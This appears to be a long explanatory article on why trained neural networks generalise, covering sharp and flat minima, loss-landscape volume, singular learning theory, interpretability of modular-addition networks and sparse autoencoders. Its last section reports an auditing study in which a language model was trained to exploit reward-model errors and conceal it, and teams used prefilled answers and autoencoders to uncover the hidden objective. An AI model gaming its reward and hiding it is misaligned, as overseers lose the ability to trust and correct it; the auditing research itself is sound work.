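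### Steering a run to a bad endpoint

Those networks had seen wrong labels until the end of training. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, asked whether SGD could reach a bad solution while training only on correct labels. They chose the starting weights for this purpose:

1. Copy each training image several times, blank out a random set of pixels in each copy, and give each copy a random label.
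2. Train a network from a random start until it fits these labels.
3. Use its weights as the start of a new run on the original images with their correct labels.

The table gives test accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over five seeds. Training accuracy was practically 100% in every case.

| Training on the correct labels | Random start | Bad start |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
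| With weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With altered images | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the bad start lowered the test accuracy of plain SGD by up to 40 points. From the bad start, plain SGD moved ResNet-18's weights only about 0.2 times the length of the final weight vector, compared with 0.95 times from a random start. These distances suggest that accuracy fell because SGD changed the weights only as much as it needed to fit the correct labels, so the network kept most of what it had memorised. Gradient descent did much the same in the two-input network, where it went to the solution nearest its start.

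With all three additions, the distance from the bad start was 12.4 times the length of the final weights. The starting weights must therefore have been at least 11 times as long as the final ones, which means that much of the movement was shrinkage.

Zhang and colleagues had concluded that explicit regularisation, such as weight decay, is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation. This is compatible with the results of Liu and colleagues, in which plain SGD generalised fairly well without regularisation from a random start but not from a bad one. Adding momentum alone was enough to correct this, although momentum does not penalise complicated solutions. At the usual setting of 0.9, which Liu and colleagues used, momentum makes steps in a consistent direction about ten times as long, so part of its effect may come from larger steps. Larger steps also reduced the influence of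 the initial weights in experiments by Das and colleagues.

*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that training on random labels can help or hurt later training on fresh images, depending on the settings, and attributes the harm to specialisation in the later layers.

These experiments refute any claim that SGD avoids bad solutions from every start. They don't explain why it avoids them from ordinary random starts.

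### Flat and sharp minima

One long-standing explanation is that training tends to find flat minima, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss, and that flat minima generalise better. The argument for the second claim is based on description length. A network at a flat minimum still works if we round its weights, so we can write it down with fewer digits. Statistical theory predicts that, among models that fit the data equally well, those with shorter descriptions generalise better.

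Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, compared small and large batches by training six networks with Adam, either on batches of 256 examples or on batches containing a tenth of the training set. They then searched a small box around each trained network's weights for the highest loss. Their sharpness score is 100 times the rise in loss from the centre of the box to that highest point, divided by one plus the loss at the centre.

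| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 29 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 30 | 259 |
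| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 13 | 422 |

The large-batch network was sharper and less accurate in every row. Keskar and colleagues suggest that the noise in small batches pushes training out of sharp minima but not out of flat ones. However, the increase in sharpness poorly predicts the loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell by 2 points in the deep CIFAR-10 network, where sharpness rose more than 100-fold, and by 3 points in the shallow CIFAR-100 network, where sharpness rose about ninefold.

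Besides the noise, batch size also changes the number of updates in each pass through the data. One pass through the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images takes about 195 updates with batches of 256, but only 10 with batches of 5,000. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) reports that later researchers attributed the gap in accuracy to the smaller number of updates and removed it by adjusting that number. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) notes that Keskar and colleagues had also seen small-batch runs end further from their starting points. Sharpness may therefore be one of several things that change with batch size.

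Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, raised a more basic objection. It relies on the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks, which a network with two layers of one weight each is enough to show:

f(x) = w₂ · max(0, w₁x)

Suppose the only training example is input 1 with desired output 1. If w₁ is positive, the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², and the sharpness at any solution is w₁² + w₂². Multiplying w₁ by a positive number and dividing w₂ by the same number can change the sharpness but doesn't change the function.

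| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Output for 1 | Output for 5 | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| (10, 0.1) | 1 | 5 | 100.01 |
| (100, 0.01) | 1 | 5 | 10,000 |

The three networks generalise identically because they compute the same function. Dinh and colleagues prove that the same trick can make nearly any minimum of such a network as sharp as we like.

Defining flatness by volume doesn't avoid the problem. The region around a minimum where the loss stays below a given level is a strip along the valley floor. In the example, its width at w₁ is proportional to 1/w₁, so it narrows too slowly for its total area to be finite. Dinh and colleagues prove that this volume is infinite for every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, unless all the weights in one of its layers are zero, so these minima are all equally flat by this definition.

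The objection shows that sharpness alone can't determine how well a network generalises. Sharpness may still be a useful indicator among the networks that training actually produces. Training would seldom reach (100, 0.01) from an ordinary start, and gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 could not settle there, because it can only settle where the sharpness is no more than 20. Measures that scale each perturbation to the size of the weights, such as filter normalisation, also avoid much of the problem.

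Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, used a scaled measure of this kind and still found sharp minima that generalise better than flat ones. They trained one network on 60 MNIST images and another on all 60,000. Both fit the 60 images, so both are solutions in the landscape that those images define. The researchers moved each network's weights in 500 random directions and measured how far the weights could move before the loss on the 60 images rose above a threshold. The weights of the network trained on 60 images could move further, so it was in the flatter minimum. Its test accuracy was about 67%, compared with about 98% for the other network.

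Sharp minima can also generalise badly. When Fan and colleagues "poisoned" networks by adding wrongly labelled images to the training set, the networks ended up in sharp minima and generalised badly. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which modifies gradient descent to look for flat regions, modestly improved accuracy. Fan and colleagues argue that most sharp minima generalise badly and a few generalise very well, so searching for flatness is reasonable when the data are fixed. Adding correct data helps much more, because it removes the flat solutions that don't generalise.

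### Guessing the weights

In a network with N weights, a region twice as wide in every direction has 2ᴺ times the volume, so even slight differences in width become enormous differences in volume. According to the volume hypothesis, training finds solutions that generalise because they fill most of the low-loss part of parameter space, and almost any method that reaches low loss would find them too.

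The most direct way to test whether good generalisation depends on gradient descent is to find solutions without it. Chiang and colleagues (2022), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, tried "guess and check", which draws all the weights at random, measures the training loss, and repeats until the loss falls below a threshold. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, report that networks found by this and similar gradient-free methods generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent, at least on very simple tasks. This suggests that gradient descent was not needed for good generalisation on those tasks.

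For example, suppose we draw the weights a and b of the two-input network a·x₁ + b·x₂ from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, and keep only the pairs whose sum is almost exactly 1. This selection doesn't affect the distribution of a − b, because the sum and difference of two such numbers are independent. The output for (1, 0) is half the sum plus half the difference, so it averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.71. In the previous section, gradient descent from starting weights drawn from the same normal distribution gave the same distribution of outputs.

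Whether guessing matches training depends on the optimiser. In the earlier variant where x₂ is always twice x₁, guessing matches gradient descent but not an optimiser that uses only the sign of each slope. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that a similar effect might explain why Adam sometimes generalises worse than SGD. Adam rescales its steps, which may partly cancel the advantage in volume that an architecture gives to simple functions.

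Guess and check is feasible only for tiny problems. If a random network's answers to n yes-or-no questions were independent coin flips, matching all the correct answers would take 2ⁿ guesses on average, or about a million for 20 questions and 10³⁰ for 100. Random networks do better when the answers follow a simple rule, because they tend to compute simple functions. But guessing becomes impossible even for the two-input network if we draw its weights with a standard deviation of 0.02. Fewer than one guess in 10²⁷⁰ would then have a sum as high as 1, while gradient descent reaches that sum in a few dozen steps.

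*Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost* (Mingard et al., 2021) compares SGD with Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior, a probability for each possible answer, and updates it with data to get a posterior. Here the prior for a function is the probability that a randomly initialised network computes it. If every function that fits the data exactly is equally good, updating just removes the ones that don't fit, as guess and check does. According to Scherlis and Belrose, the paper found evidence that SGD picks functions with approximately these posterior probabilities.

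### The volume around a trained network

When guessing is impossible, researchers can start from a trained network and estimate how likely a random guess would be to land near it. Scherlis and Belrose call this probability the local volume. A nearby network counts if it lies on a straight line from the trained one along which the average KL divergence from the trained network stays below 0.01 nats. They estimate the volume as follows:

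1. Choose a random direction and find the distance r at which the divergence reaches the limit.
2. Repeat for many directions. In n dimensions, the volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ.
3. Weight each point by its probability under the distribution that supplies the initial weights. This keeps the total finite even when some weights have no effect on the output.

A few rare directions determine the average of rⁿ, so sampling random directions can badly underestimate the volume. Suppose a region in 1,000 dimensions extends 10 units along half of its axes and 0.1 along the other half. Its volume equals that of a ball with radius 1. A random direction mixes all the axes, and because of the short ones, the region extends only about 0.14 units that way. The volume calculated from a typical direction is therefore too small by a factor of about 10⁸⁵⁰. Taking more samples would not help, because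 the long directions are too rare to find by chance.

Scherlis and Belrose therefore choose flat directions more often and correct the estimate to account for this. They identify these directions from the running average of squared gradients that Adam already keeps for each weight. The corrected method can still badly underestimate the volume but is very unlikely to overestimate it by much, so the largest estimate is usually the best.

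For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, the estimated probability is 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million, or about 39 bits of information per weight. Computers commonly store a weight in 32 bits or fewer, so the estimate can't be a close measure of how much information the model contains. The method may have missed much of the volume. Trained weights may also lie far outside the usual range of initial ones, which would make them improbable for a reason that has little to do with complexity. Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the truth.

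Comparing local volumes between networks is more useful than looking at the absolute volume for one network. Scherlis and Belrose trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with an extra loss term that rewarded poor performance on a separate set of images. The second network fitted the training data but generalised worse, and it ended with a smaller local volume. The difference appeared even on training images where the two networks behaved alike. For much of training, however, the second network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below that of the normal network only after about 30,000 steps, when its performance on new images also became clearly worse.

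Fan and colleagues measured volume in terms of training loss and found the same for poisoned networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Wrong labels amounting to about 3% of the original dataset noticeably shrank the volume. They also explained the role of data by finding that the volume of each solution shrank as the training set grew, but shrank faster for solutions that generalised badly. In one type of MNIST network, the largest radius around the trained solution was proportional to D^−0.18, where D is the number of training images. Going from 60 images to 60,000 reduces that radius to about 28%. In a network with 42,200 weights, that alone would shrink the volume by a factor of about 10²³⁰⁰⁰.

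In two other tasks, separating the arms of a spiral and modular arithmetic, the results fitted the hypothesis less well. With enough data, training sometimes found solutions with less volume than those from still larger datasets. Fan and colleagues reply that many small regions can together have more volume than one large region. This is true, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because nobody can count the regions. Their modular arithmetic networks also generalised late, as in grokking, and the volume shrank steadily as training moved from a large region that generalised badly to a small one that generalised well.

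Scherlis and Belrose think that the strongest form of the hypothesis, in which trained networks are exact samples from the Bayesian posterior, is probably false for real networks. Within a basin, gradient descent quickly removes differences along steep directions but barely changes those along flat ones, so its endpoints don't follow the posterior. They find it more plausible that the probability of training ending in a given basin is roughly proportional to the basin's volume. To test this precisely, they propose measuring the volume of starting points from which training leads to a given behaviour, which would almost equal the probability that training produces that behaviour. Local volume gives only the probability of guessing it.

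### What the optimiser contributes

If volume were the full explanation, any method that reached the same low loss would give similar networks. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* compares SGD with L-BFGS, which estimates curvature from recent gradients and moves further along flat directions than along steep ones. The study's version of L-BFGS also searched at each step for the step length that lowered the loss most. Each optimiser trained four small networks on MNIST from 75 random starts, and the researchers analysed the 48 runs with the lowest training loss.

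The lowest test loss reached during training was similar for L-BFGS and SGD. When training continued past that point, L-BFGS reached much lower training losses than SGD, but its test loss rose sharply for three of the four networks. The exception was an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input.

The researchers also joined pairs of solutions with curved paths, which they adjusted to keep the loss low. For all the networks except the autoencoder, the highest loss on the path was greater between L-BFGS solutions than between SGD solutions. The L-BFGS solutions were also further apart. For the autoencoder and an LSTM, this difference in distance was almost as large when the comparison used weights from the point of lowest test loss.

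The optimiser therefore affected which solutions the runs reached and how badly they overfitted without early stopping. It had little effect on the best test loss reached during training, which suggests that much of the good generalisation came from something the runs shared, such as the architecture and the data. The study can't show which feature of SGD made the difference. SGD used random batches of 64 images and L-BFGS used the whole training set, so they differed in noise as well as in their use of curvature. L-BFGS also fitted the training data more closely, and SGD might also have overfitted more with further training.

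### Singular learning theory

Dinh and colleagues showed that the width of a valley can change without any change in the function. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, uses a different property, namely how fast the low-loss region shrinks as the loss limit becomes stricter. Let V(ε) be the volume near a minimum where the loss is less than ε above its lowest value. For small ε, and apart from logarithmic factors,

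V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. With a single weight w, the "volume" is just the width of an interval:

| Loss | Width at ε = 10⁻⁸ | Width at ε = 10⁻¹² | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.0002 | 0.000002 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 0.02 | 0.002 | 1/4 |

Making the limit 10,000 times stricter shrinks the first interval 100-fold but the second only tenfold. A lower λ means that the low-loss region shrinks more slowly as the limit gets stricter. An ordinary bowl with N weights, curved in every direction, has λ = N/2. Directions that don't affect the loss reduce λ. The two-weight network has λ = 1/2 at (1, 1), instead of the 1 expected for a two-weight bowl, because only movement across the valley changes the loss. Moving to (100, 0.01) makes the valley about 70 times narrower at every small ε, but the exponent is still 1/2, so the rescaling objection does not apply to λ.

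In classical statistics, the number of parameters measures a model's complexity, so a network with a billion weights should overfit badly. In singular learning theory, λ measures complexity instead, and it can be much smaller than half the number of weights. The talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares λ to the length of the program that a network has learned.

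Nobody can calculate λ directly for a large network, but sampling can estimate it. If we draw weights near a minimum with probability proportional to e^(−kΔ), where Δ is the rise in loss and k is a large number, the average rise is λ/k. For example, it is 1/(2k) for w² and 1/(4k) for w⁴. To sample with roughly these probabilities, researchers add noise to gradient steps around the trained network, along with a pull back towards the trained weights. They then multiply the average rise by k to estimate λ. The average takes many passes through the data to settle, which is one reason Scherlis and Belrose prefer their faster measure.

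Researchers have tracked the coefficient mainly in small models. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) cites studies of small transformers that first learned which token tends to follow which, then longer sequences, then more complex patterns such as nested brackets. Scherlis and Belrose cite the same studies as evidence that the coefficient is a useful measure of complexity. They expect complexity to rise as a model learns, but mention that the coefficient has also fallen while networks seem to consolidate what they know.

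### When the simpler solution wins

The theory also predicts when a simple solution will beat a more accurate one. In Bayesian inference with n training examples, the posterior probability of a region depends on how low its loss is and how much room it has. A solution with average loss L contributes a factor of e^(−nL). The usable room around it is the part where the loss is within about 1/n of the minimum, which has a volume of about n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm of the product gives

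F = nL + λ log n

Physicists call such a quantity a free energy. The solution with the lower F is more probable. Since n grows faster than log n, the more accurate solution is favored once there are enough data, but with fewer examples a simpler, less accurate solution can be the more probable one.

Suppose solution U has λ = 100, and solution V has λ = 200 but an average loss 0.01 nats lower. The table gives each solution's advantage in nats.

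| Training examples | V's advantage from accuracy | U's advantage from simplicity | More probable solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 921 | U |
| 117,000 | 1,170 | 1,167 | About equal |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,382 | V |

At 10,000 examples, U is more probable by a factor of e⁸²¹, even though the data define V as the better solution. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues are concerned about cases where V is the behaviour developers intended and U is a shortcut that works on most of the training data. Training could then settle on the shortcut even if the dataset specified the intended behaviour perfectly.

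The simpler solution can be the better one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Carroll and others, in which transformers learned to continue a linear relationship from examples in the prompt. SGD first approached a simpler solution, with a lower estimated λ, that works for new relationships. It then moved to one with a higher λ that had memorised the relationships in the training data. This order matched the theory, with training steps standing in for the number of examples, but a developer who wanted a general method would have preferred the first solution.

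That substitution is also the weak point of the argument. The formula describes Bayesian inference, which considers all settings of the weights at once, whereas a training run follows one path and may never come near the most probable region. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues accept this and treat the theory as a guide to what to look for in real networks. The Carroll result is encouraging, but it comes from a small model on an artificial task.

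### From small networks to language models

On the simplest tasks, guess-and-check experiments indicate that most of the weight settings that fit the training data also generalise reasonably well. There are many solutions that generalise badly, but they occupy so little of weight space that random guessing is unlikely to find one. The smaller volumes around poisoned networks are less direct evidence that the same is true of larger image classifiers.

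No comparable evidence exists for large language models. Random guessing is infeasible at that size. Scherlis and Belrose measured a single small language model at different stages of training and had no badly generalising version to compare it with. Fan and colleagues say it is unknown whether their pattern appears in language modelling. Developers of large models also seldom use plain SGD, and changing the optimiser can make the results of training stop matching those of random guessing, as in the two-input example.

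Even where the volume argument works, it has so far been applied only to new examples of the same kind as the training data. A typical solution can be reliable on those examples and still give arbitrary outputs on other inputs, as the sampled two-input networks did.

The same applies to the neighbourhood around Pythia 31M. Scherlis and Belrose averaged the divergence over 20 passages of text, so the region they measured may include networks that agree with Pythia on nearly all ordinary text but behave quite differently on rare inputs.

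## Comparisons of what trained networks compute inside

Two networks can give the same answer to every test question but compute it differently. In the two-input example, no test on data like the training data could distinguish the weights (0.5, 0.5) from (1.3, −0.3). Anyone who reads the weights can tell the two networks apart, and can also calculate what each will return for (1, 0) without running it. If researchers could read large networks this way, they could predict behaviour on untested inputs.

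Researchers can compare two trained networks by running both on the same inputs, recording the activations of their internal units and calculating a similarity score. This works for networks of any size, but the score does not explain what either network computes. Researchers can also work out from a network's weights and activations what algorithm it uses, then alter parts of the network to check. This approach, called mechanistic interpretability, takes a great deal of labour and has fully succeeded only on small networks.

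Anyone scoring the similarity of two networks must decide which differences to ignore, such as the arbitrary order of the units. Canonical correlation analysis finds combinations of units in the two networks that rise and fall together. Centred kernel alignment measures whether inputs with similar representations in one network also have similar representations in the other. Model stitching feeds the early layers of one network into the later layers of another and measures how well the hybrid performs. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) mention all three in *A Toy Model of Universality* but doubt that such methods measure the right thing, because nonlinear networks may learn similar features in different ways.

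### Adding on a clock

Modular addition, a relative of the task that first showed grokking, is the standard case for reconstructing what a trained network computes. The network receives two numbers as arbitrary symbols and must return the remainder when their sum is divided by a fixed number. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used 59, which gives only 3,481 possible inputs, so researchers can test them all.

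An earlier group had found that a small transformer solved such problems by adding angles. Zhong and colleagues call this the clock algorithm. To compute 8 + 7 modulo 12:

1. Place each number on a circle, with 30° per unit. The number 8 is at 240° and 7 is at 210°. The network stores them as coordinates, (−0.50, −0.87) and (−0.87, −0.50).
2. Add the angles. The sum is 450°, which is the same direction as 90°. Since the network has coordinates and not angles, it needs the identities cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B. They give 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, which is the point (0, 1).
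3. Score every possible answer c by cos(90° − 30°c). The answer 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9 scores −1.

Step 2 multiplies a value that depends on one input by a value that depends on the other. Attention can do this, but it is awkward for ReLU layers. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention at a constant value, their network used a different procedure, which they call the pizza algorithm:

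1. Place the numbers on the circle as before.
2. Average the two points. For 8 and 7 the result is (−0.68, −0.68), which lies inside the circle at 225°, halfway between the two angles.
3. Double the angle, which again gives 90°. This needs no multiplication, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and ReLU units can easily compute an absolute value. If the average is (x, y), then |x| − |y| is 0 and (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 is 0.97, so the new point is (0, 0.97).
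4. Score the answers as before.

The circuits in trained networks use a more complicated approximation in step 3. All pairs whose sums have the same remainder have their averages on one line through the centre. For example, the average for 1 and 2 is at 45°, directly opposite the average for 8 and 7, and doubling either angle gives the same direction, 90°.

The pizza algorithm works poorly when the two numbers being added are opposite each other on the circle. For 8 + 2, the points are at 240° and 60°, so their average is the centre of the circle and every answer scores zero. With 59 evenly spaced numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but pairs that are nearly opposite produce weak scores. Networks compensate with several circles that arrange the numbers differently. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, it got 32.8% of the sums right, compared with 91.4% with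 three circles and 100% with the whole network.

The researchers used this weakness to tell the algorithms apart. In the pizza algorithm, the score of the correct answer shrinks as the two inputs move apart on the circle, whereas in the clock algorithm it should not. When they isolated one circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%. So the two networks gave the same answers with different degrees of confidence.

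### What decides the algorithm, and whether there are two

Zhong and colleagues trained networks on the same task with different mixes of constant and ordinary attention, and found that the architecture affected which algorithm the networks learned. Networks with mostly constant attention learned the pizza algorithm, and those with mostly ordinary attention learned the clock algorithm, with a sharp boundary between them. Wider networks still learned the pizza algorithm at higher shares of ordinary attention. The researchers suggest that extra width strengthens the linear layers more than it strengthens attention.

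But these two algorithms cover only a minority of the networks. In the study, 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The others used lines or more complicated curves, and the paper does not explain most of their workings.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network trained by Zhong and colleagues, and examined all the neurons belonging to one circle together. In both networks, the inputs to these neurons formed the same flat disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variance. Adding two points on a circle produces such a disc. The neurons in both networks also responded most strongly when the two numbers were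 close together, which was supposed to distinguish the pizza from the clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both kinds of network as using an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. In the exact version, the remainders after division by 3 and by 4 together identify any number from 0 to 11. To add 8 and 7 modulo 12, for example, we find that the sum leaves remainders of 0 and 3, and the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves both is 3. The networks add modulo 59, which is prime, so they have no exact divisors to use. But if a circle goes round 15 times over the 59 numbers, its neurons respond similarly to numbers about four (59/15) apart. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down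 to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and the correct answer is the one that fits every set.

Whether two networks "use the same algorithm" therefore depends on how detailed the description is. Zhong and colleagues measured a large difference in the output scores. On a scale where 0 means that the correct answer's score depends only on the distance between the inputs, the pizza network was at 0.17 and the clock network at 0.85. This difference could affect behaviour if someone damaged the networks or added noise. The pizza network should then fail first on nearly opposite pairs, which an abstract description covering both networks would not predict.

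### One kind of network, two explanations

The universality hypothesis is that different networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. If it is true, findings about one network carry over to others. Chughtai and colleagues tested it on a family of tasks that includes modular addition. In their main example, a network with one hidden layer receives two of the 120 ways to rearrange five items and must return the rearrangement that results from doing one after the other.

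Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and compares the product with every possible answer. Several basic sets of matrices would work as building blocks, and across 50 seeds, the networks differed in which sets they used and how many. The researchers call this evidence for weak universality, in which all networks follow the same general method, and against strong universality, in which they would also have the same features and circuits.

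Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment but found no sign that the networks multiply matrices, apart from a trivial case in which each matrix is a single number. On their account, neurons sort the rearrangements into classes called cosets, such as all those that put item 1 in place 5. Each neuron receives one signal from each of the two inputs, and the signals cancel if the combined rearrangement belongs to the neuron's class. If the neuron is active, the combined rearrangement is therefore not in that class.

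They tested this by altering 128 trained networks in ways whose effects they could predict. On their account, only the cancellation matters, so reversing both signals should not hurt performance, while reversing just one should severely damage it.

| Change to the networks | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Swap the encodings of the two inputs | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's signal | 0% |
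| Reverse the sign of both signals | 100% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% |

The last change, replacing ReLU with an absolute value, even lowered the loss, which the matrix account does not predict. The coset account explains the drop, because an absolute value is positive whenever the terms fail to cancel, while ReLU outputs zero when their sum is negative.

A close fit between a theory and a network's activations doesn't rule out another theory that fits as well. As evidence for matrices, Chughtai and colleagues showed that just two patterns predicted by their algorithm explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's output scores, and that replacing the scores with those patterns reduced the test loss by 70%. But Stander and colleagues prove that a network that counts shared cosets would also produce scores that correlate with those patterns.

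Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both groups had overlooked and used it to bring the two accounts closer together. They also proposed a stricter test of an explanation, using a program that takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation, calculates how far the network can depart from the explanation, and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. If the explanation is wrong, the guarantee still holds, but the guaranteed accuracy is low. A good explanation should guarantee a high accuracy with less computation than testing the network on all 14,400 pairs of inputs.

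With their explanation, they could guarantee an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained, and the program ran three times as fast as trying every pair. They could get no useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. The weaker guarantees for the other 55% could mean that the explanation is incomplete or that the calculation was too cautious. This is the furthest reconstruction has come for a network with one hidden layer on a task with a complete mathematical theory.

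### Do larger models converge?

Most of the evidence for large models comes from comparing their activations. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises as the claim that increasingly capable models converge toward a shared representation. The hypothesis covers even models trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text.

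Huh and colleagues' main measure was mutual nearest neighbours, which *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) explains and re-examines. We take 1,024 images with matching texts, and give the images to a vision model and the texts to a language model. For each image-text pair, we list the ten other pairs with the most similar activations in each model, and find the share of the ten that appears on both lists. The score is the average share over all pairs. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues found that language models that predicted text better also scored higher when compared with a vision model.

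When *Back into Plato's Cave* repeated the comparison with about a million items, the trend weakened, plausibly because a larger collection makes the test harder. In a set of 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours of a dog photograph may just be the other animals, but a set of a million contains thousands of dogs, so the models must match on much finer distinctions.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) raised the separate problem that making models wider or deeper can by itself increase similarity scores. They corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores that arise when the two models' inputs are paired at random. After the correction, the apparent convergence in measures of overall structure largely disappeared. The models still matched on which items are close neighbours, but not on how far apart they are.

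These results can differ because two models can agree on which items are nearest neighbours without agreeing on the distances between them. If one model places three items at 0, 1 and 3 on a line and another places them at 0, 1 and 100, every item has the same nearest neighbour in both models, though the third item is much farther from the others in the second. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the original hypothesis, in its idealised mathematical form, implies equal distances, whereas its main test checked only neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* reports that agreement extends beyond local neighbourhoods to the larger pattern of relations among items, but weakens substantially when distances must match closely.

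Capable models therefore seem to organise ordinary images and texts in partly similar ways, which makes it less likely that each model represents the world in an entirely private way. This is only weak evidence that two models follow the same rule on unusual inputs, because the similarity score is an average over a chosen collection and, like the loss, barely changes when models differ only on rare items. Two models can also have similar activations that their later layers use differently.

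### A measuring tool with its own seed

Researchers who want to know what a model represents, and not just how similar it is to another, often use a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns to describe the first one's activations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains the reasoning, which is that a model may represent many more features than it has units, with only a few active on any token. The autoencoder turns each set of activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and tries to rebuild the activations from that list. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and few nonzero entries. Researchers then look at the text that activates each entry and try to interpret it.

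Some researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would reveal the features a model really uses. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared autoencoders trained on the same model and data with different random seeds. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with about 131,000 features each shared only 30% of them across seeds. This dependence on the seed appeared in several layers of three language models. It was stronger in a popular design that keeps only the largest feature activations than in an older one that penalises their total size.

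The language model was the same network every time, so the differences came from the autoencoders and are not evidence that language models trained from different seeds learn different features. Anyone who compares two models by training an autoencoder on each will find differences even if the models are identical. A fair comparison would first need to measure how much two autoencoders trained on the same model differ.

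The instability arises because an autoencoder is itself a network trained from a random start, and many solutions may rebuild the activations about equally well. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that if two features always occur together in the data, rebuilding the activations gives no reliable way to separate them, just as no training example separated a from b in the two-input network. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as one useful way to break down the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

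### Searching a model for a hidden objective

Developers can learn what they need to know from an imperfect tool. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by training a model with a known flaw and asking teams who didn't know what the flaw was to find it.

The flaw concerned reward models, which imitate human ratings to score a language model's responses as it trains by trial and error. The researchers first trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors and conceal that it was doing so. The model also began to exploit the other five, along with new errors described in a prompt. This was the evidence that it had learned a general objective of pleasing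 reward models, not just 47 separate habits.

Four teams investigated the model. The table gives the time each took to discover that the model had learned about the supposed errors.

| Team | Access | Hours with someone at work | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no autoencoders | 6 | 10 |
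| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Not found after 14 | Not found after 70 |

All three successful teams found the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the pretraining texts they received. Team 1 entered a sentence about an AI model with concerning behaviours and found that one of the autoencoder features it activated was connected with reward models. Team 3 had access to the weights but never used them. The team wrote the beginning of an answer in which the model reminded itself what not to mention, then let the model continue. The continuations mentioned reward models and a fictional study, which gave the team words to search for in the data.

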